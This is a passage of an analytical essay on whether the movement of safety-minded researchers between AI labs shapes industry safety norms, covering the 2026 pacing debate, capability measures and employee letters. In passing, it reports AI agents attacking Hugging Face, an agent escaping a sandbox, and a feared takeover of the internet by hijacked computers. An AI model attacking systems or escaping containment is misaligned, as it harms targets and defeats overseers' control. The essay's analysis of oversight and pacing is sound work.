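Exceptions can spread between labs just as safeguards can. In October 2024 Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. If every lab has such a clause, one careless lab can release a dangerous model and allow all the others to lower their safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly works against this, because the company promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety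 efforts, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

It is much less clear that sorting caused Anthropic to lower its standards. That would require worried people to have left Anthropic's rivals, the rivals to have sped up because they left, and Anthropic to have relaxed its standards in response. Anthropic's own statements give some support for the last step, but there is almost no support for the second, since OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to move fast whoever worked for them.

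Sorting had also given Anthropic many worried employees, who might have protected the promise by threatening to leave together. They did not revolt publicly, perhaps because many of them accepted the argument that Anthropic should not pause alone. Zarkesh's letter shows that at least one employee found the change disturbing.

### Competing for worried recruits

Dario Amodei thinks hiring has improved standards across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

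This is the most direct testimony that sorting can improve a lab that worried people avoid. It comes from someone who has seen thousands of candidates, and the mechanism he describes makes sense. But he doesn't name any practice that was copied or any company that copied one, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic's success makes everyone safer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise the practice whether or not it affected their decision. This can lead the rival lab to overestimate how much recruits care. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. Safety improves even if the rival adopts the practice because of a misunderstanding, though it might drop the practice once it notices that nobody asks about it any more.

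Recruits also see some practices much more easily than others. A published whistleblowing policy costs little and looks good in an interview. OpenAI introduced its new system for monitoring models after its agents had attacked another company. It estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and it's hard to imagine a lab spending that much to win over a few dozen candidates.

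Leading such a race also has a downside. Amodei accepts that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this means Anthropic encourages two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how good safety is at the "top", and he thinks it is still woefully inadequate.

Recruiters often ask people why they turned down an offer, so labs may already have the data to test Amodei's claim. If the share who mention a particular safety practice rises before a lab adopts it and falls afterwards, that would be good evidence that recruiting caused the change. The evidence would be weaker if the share rose only after a scandal, since the scandal could have influenced both the candidates and the lab.

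### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

In 2026 the leaders of different labs moved closer together in their public statements about risk, whereas drift should make them disagree more and more. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic said in June that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible, and that Altman and Jakub Pachocki took a similar position within about a week. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July, with signers from rival labs.

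In September, Amodei made his own call to pace frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

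He proposed three steps: labs would give outside assessors employee-like access, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which was the only step a company could take alone. Most of the slowdown would come from the other two.

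Altman and Elon Musk soon backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). xAI was missing from the employee letter in July, so either a leader's public position is a poor guide to what staff think, or the letter didn't reveal much about xAI.

Amodei probably didn't persuade Altman, because OpenAI had already slowed down in August, before the essay appeared. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its two main reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. The framework therefore affected the lab's plans,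 although an accident also gave it reason to slow down.

In November the two labs proposed different kinds of limit. Amodei set out principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He suggested that a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI's leaders wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI.

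OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model always gives a probability of one in eight to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. Its loss, the figure researchers use more often, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 2.1. If the probability rises to one in six, perplexity falls to 6 and loss to about 1.8.

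Pachocki had published OpenAI's own figures a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to outweigh this. Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

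On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that he was "responding in kind". He offered to work on shared measures but objected to a limit based on loss, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can make a model far better at writing code or breaking into computers without changing its pretraining loss.

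This exchange looks like a race to the top with the roles reversed. Researchers worried about risk had been leaving OpenAI for years, yet OpenAI made a disclosure that had downsides for the company, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Recruiting played no obvious part. The norm spread because OpenAI had gone first in public and Anthropic would have looked secretive if it had refused.

Labs have only partly acted on their statements. OpenAI slowed its training, and it says it paused again in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a sandbox. Anthropic delayed its next frontier model. Both have let in assessors. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's November proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Anthropic has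 also published figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect those figures to shift if labs coordinated on pacing, which suggests that the larger changes still depend on an agreement.

A lab commits itself to little when its statement depends on everyone else agreeing. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the agreement between the labs rare but notes that other forces still push for speed. Some of the most worried people outside the labs think the leaders haven't moved far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need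 an international deal. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Still, Altman and Amodei proposed limits on the same day, which is evidence against the stronger claim that sorting has driven the views of the labs' leaders far apart. They may have converged because they saw the same accidents and the same rapid progress in their own models. Their staffs' views could still be drifting apart, but nobody can tell without a survey of each lab.

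### Defending a rival's limits

Employees can also press their own company to adopt another company's norm, without changing jobs. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models in classified military work. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. More than 100 Google AI employees then asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to set the same limits, according to The Decoder. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

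The joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies' leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures early on, and there were nearly 900 by 10 March. That day, Fortune (2026) reported that employees of the two companies, acting in a personal capacity, had taken the unusual step of backing Anthropic, a competitor, in its court case against the government.

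The effect on their employers is uncertain. Altman said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models control autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating with the Pentagon. He announced a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, Hvylya reports, citing *The Atlantic*. Other labs also kept pursuing defence contracts, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. At least one person, OpenAI's former hardware and robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned.

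None of this requires a high estimate of catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds talk of extinction absurd can strongly object to spying on citizens, and one who fears extinction might want a democratic army to have the best AI. Still, the letters show that employees can defend a norm their lab's leaders haven't adopted. If everyone who liked Anthropic's limits had already moved to Anthropic, nobody at Google would have written to Dean. A race to the top similarly requires worried recruits to be open to more than one lab, since a lab has no reason to please people who will never consider working there.

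### Competition, law and accidents

Hiring may have little effect on safety norms, and a sceptic could explain the whole history of these norms without mentioning where any researcher worked. Summit deadlines explain when most safety frameworks appeared, competition helps explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and an attack by runaway agents explains why OpenAI stopped training for two weeks.

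I think the sceptic is mostly right about timing, because staff views change slowly and norms have often changed within days of an accident or a deadline. But labs can respond differently to the same accident. A lab where everyone shared Yann LeCun's view of the Hugging Face attack might only have rebuilt its sandboxes. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes but also decided to require better evidence of alignment throughout training, which makes sense only if the agents' behaviour was part of the problem.

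Earlier employees also shaped the rules already in place when the accident happened. OpenAI's staff had written a "Critical" level for cyberattacks into the first version of its framework in 2023, and the company used a later version when it judged Astra in 2026. A norm can therefore survive after the people who argued for it leave, though it may survive less well if their successors have to interpret an ambiguous test and would rather not find a problem.

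California's SB 53 weakens the effect of sorting but doesn't remove it. The law makes it harder for a lab to have no standards, because it holds large developers to their frameworks whether or not their staff care about safety. But each lab still writes its own framework, so people inside decide how strict it will be, and they can choose weak standards.

A better test would compare how several labs responded to the same accident. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If labs whose staff were more worried about risk had reviewed their own systems sooner, paused more work and found more problems, that would suggest that where researchers choose to work affects safety practices even when an accident prompts the change. OpenAI and Anthropic have described much of what they did, but the comparison isn't possible without equally detailed accounts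 from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Chinese labs and open weights

Almost all of this evidence comes from a few American or American-owned companies. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and a group of Chinese developers made separate safety commitments in December 2024. These commitments show that the language of safety frameworks has reached China, but not how seriously labs there take it or whether researchers worried about risk gather in particular companies. The published ratios of job moves don't cover Chinese labs, and a Chinese researcher who wants a more cautious employer may have no equivalent of Anthropic to join.

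When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, where the developer can't monitor its use. A lab that publishes weights can therefore copy Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities, but if it copies the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, users can remove them. Its staff have to raise objections before release, because the lab can't take the model back afterwards.
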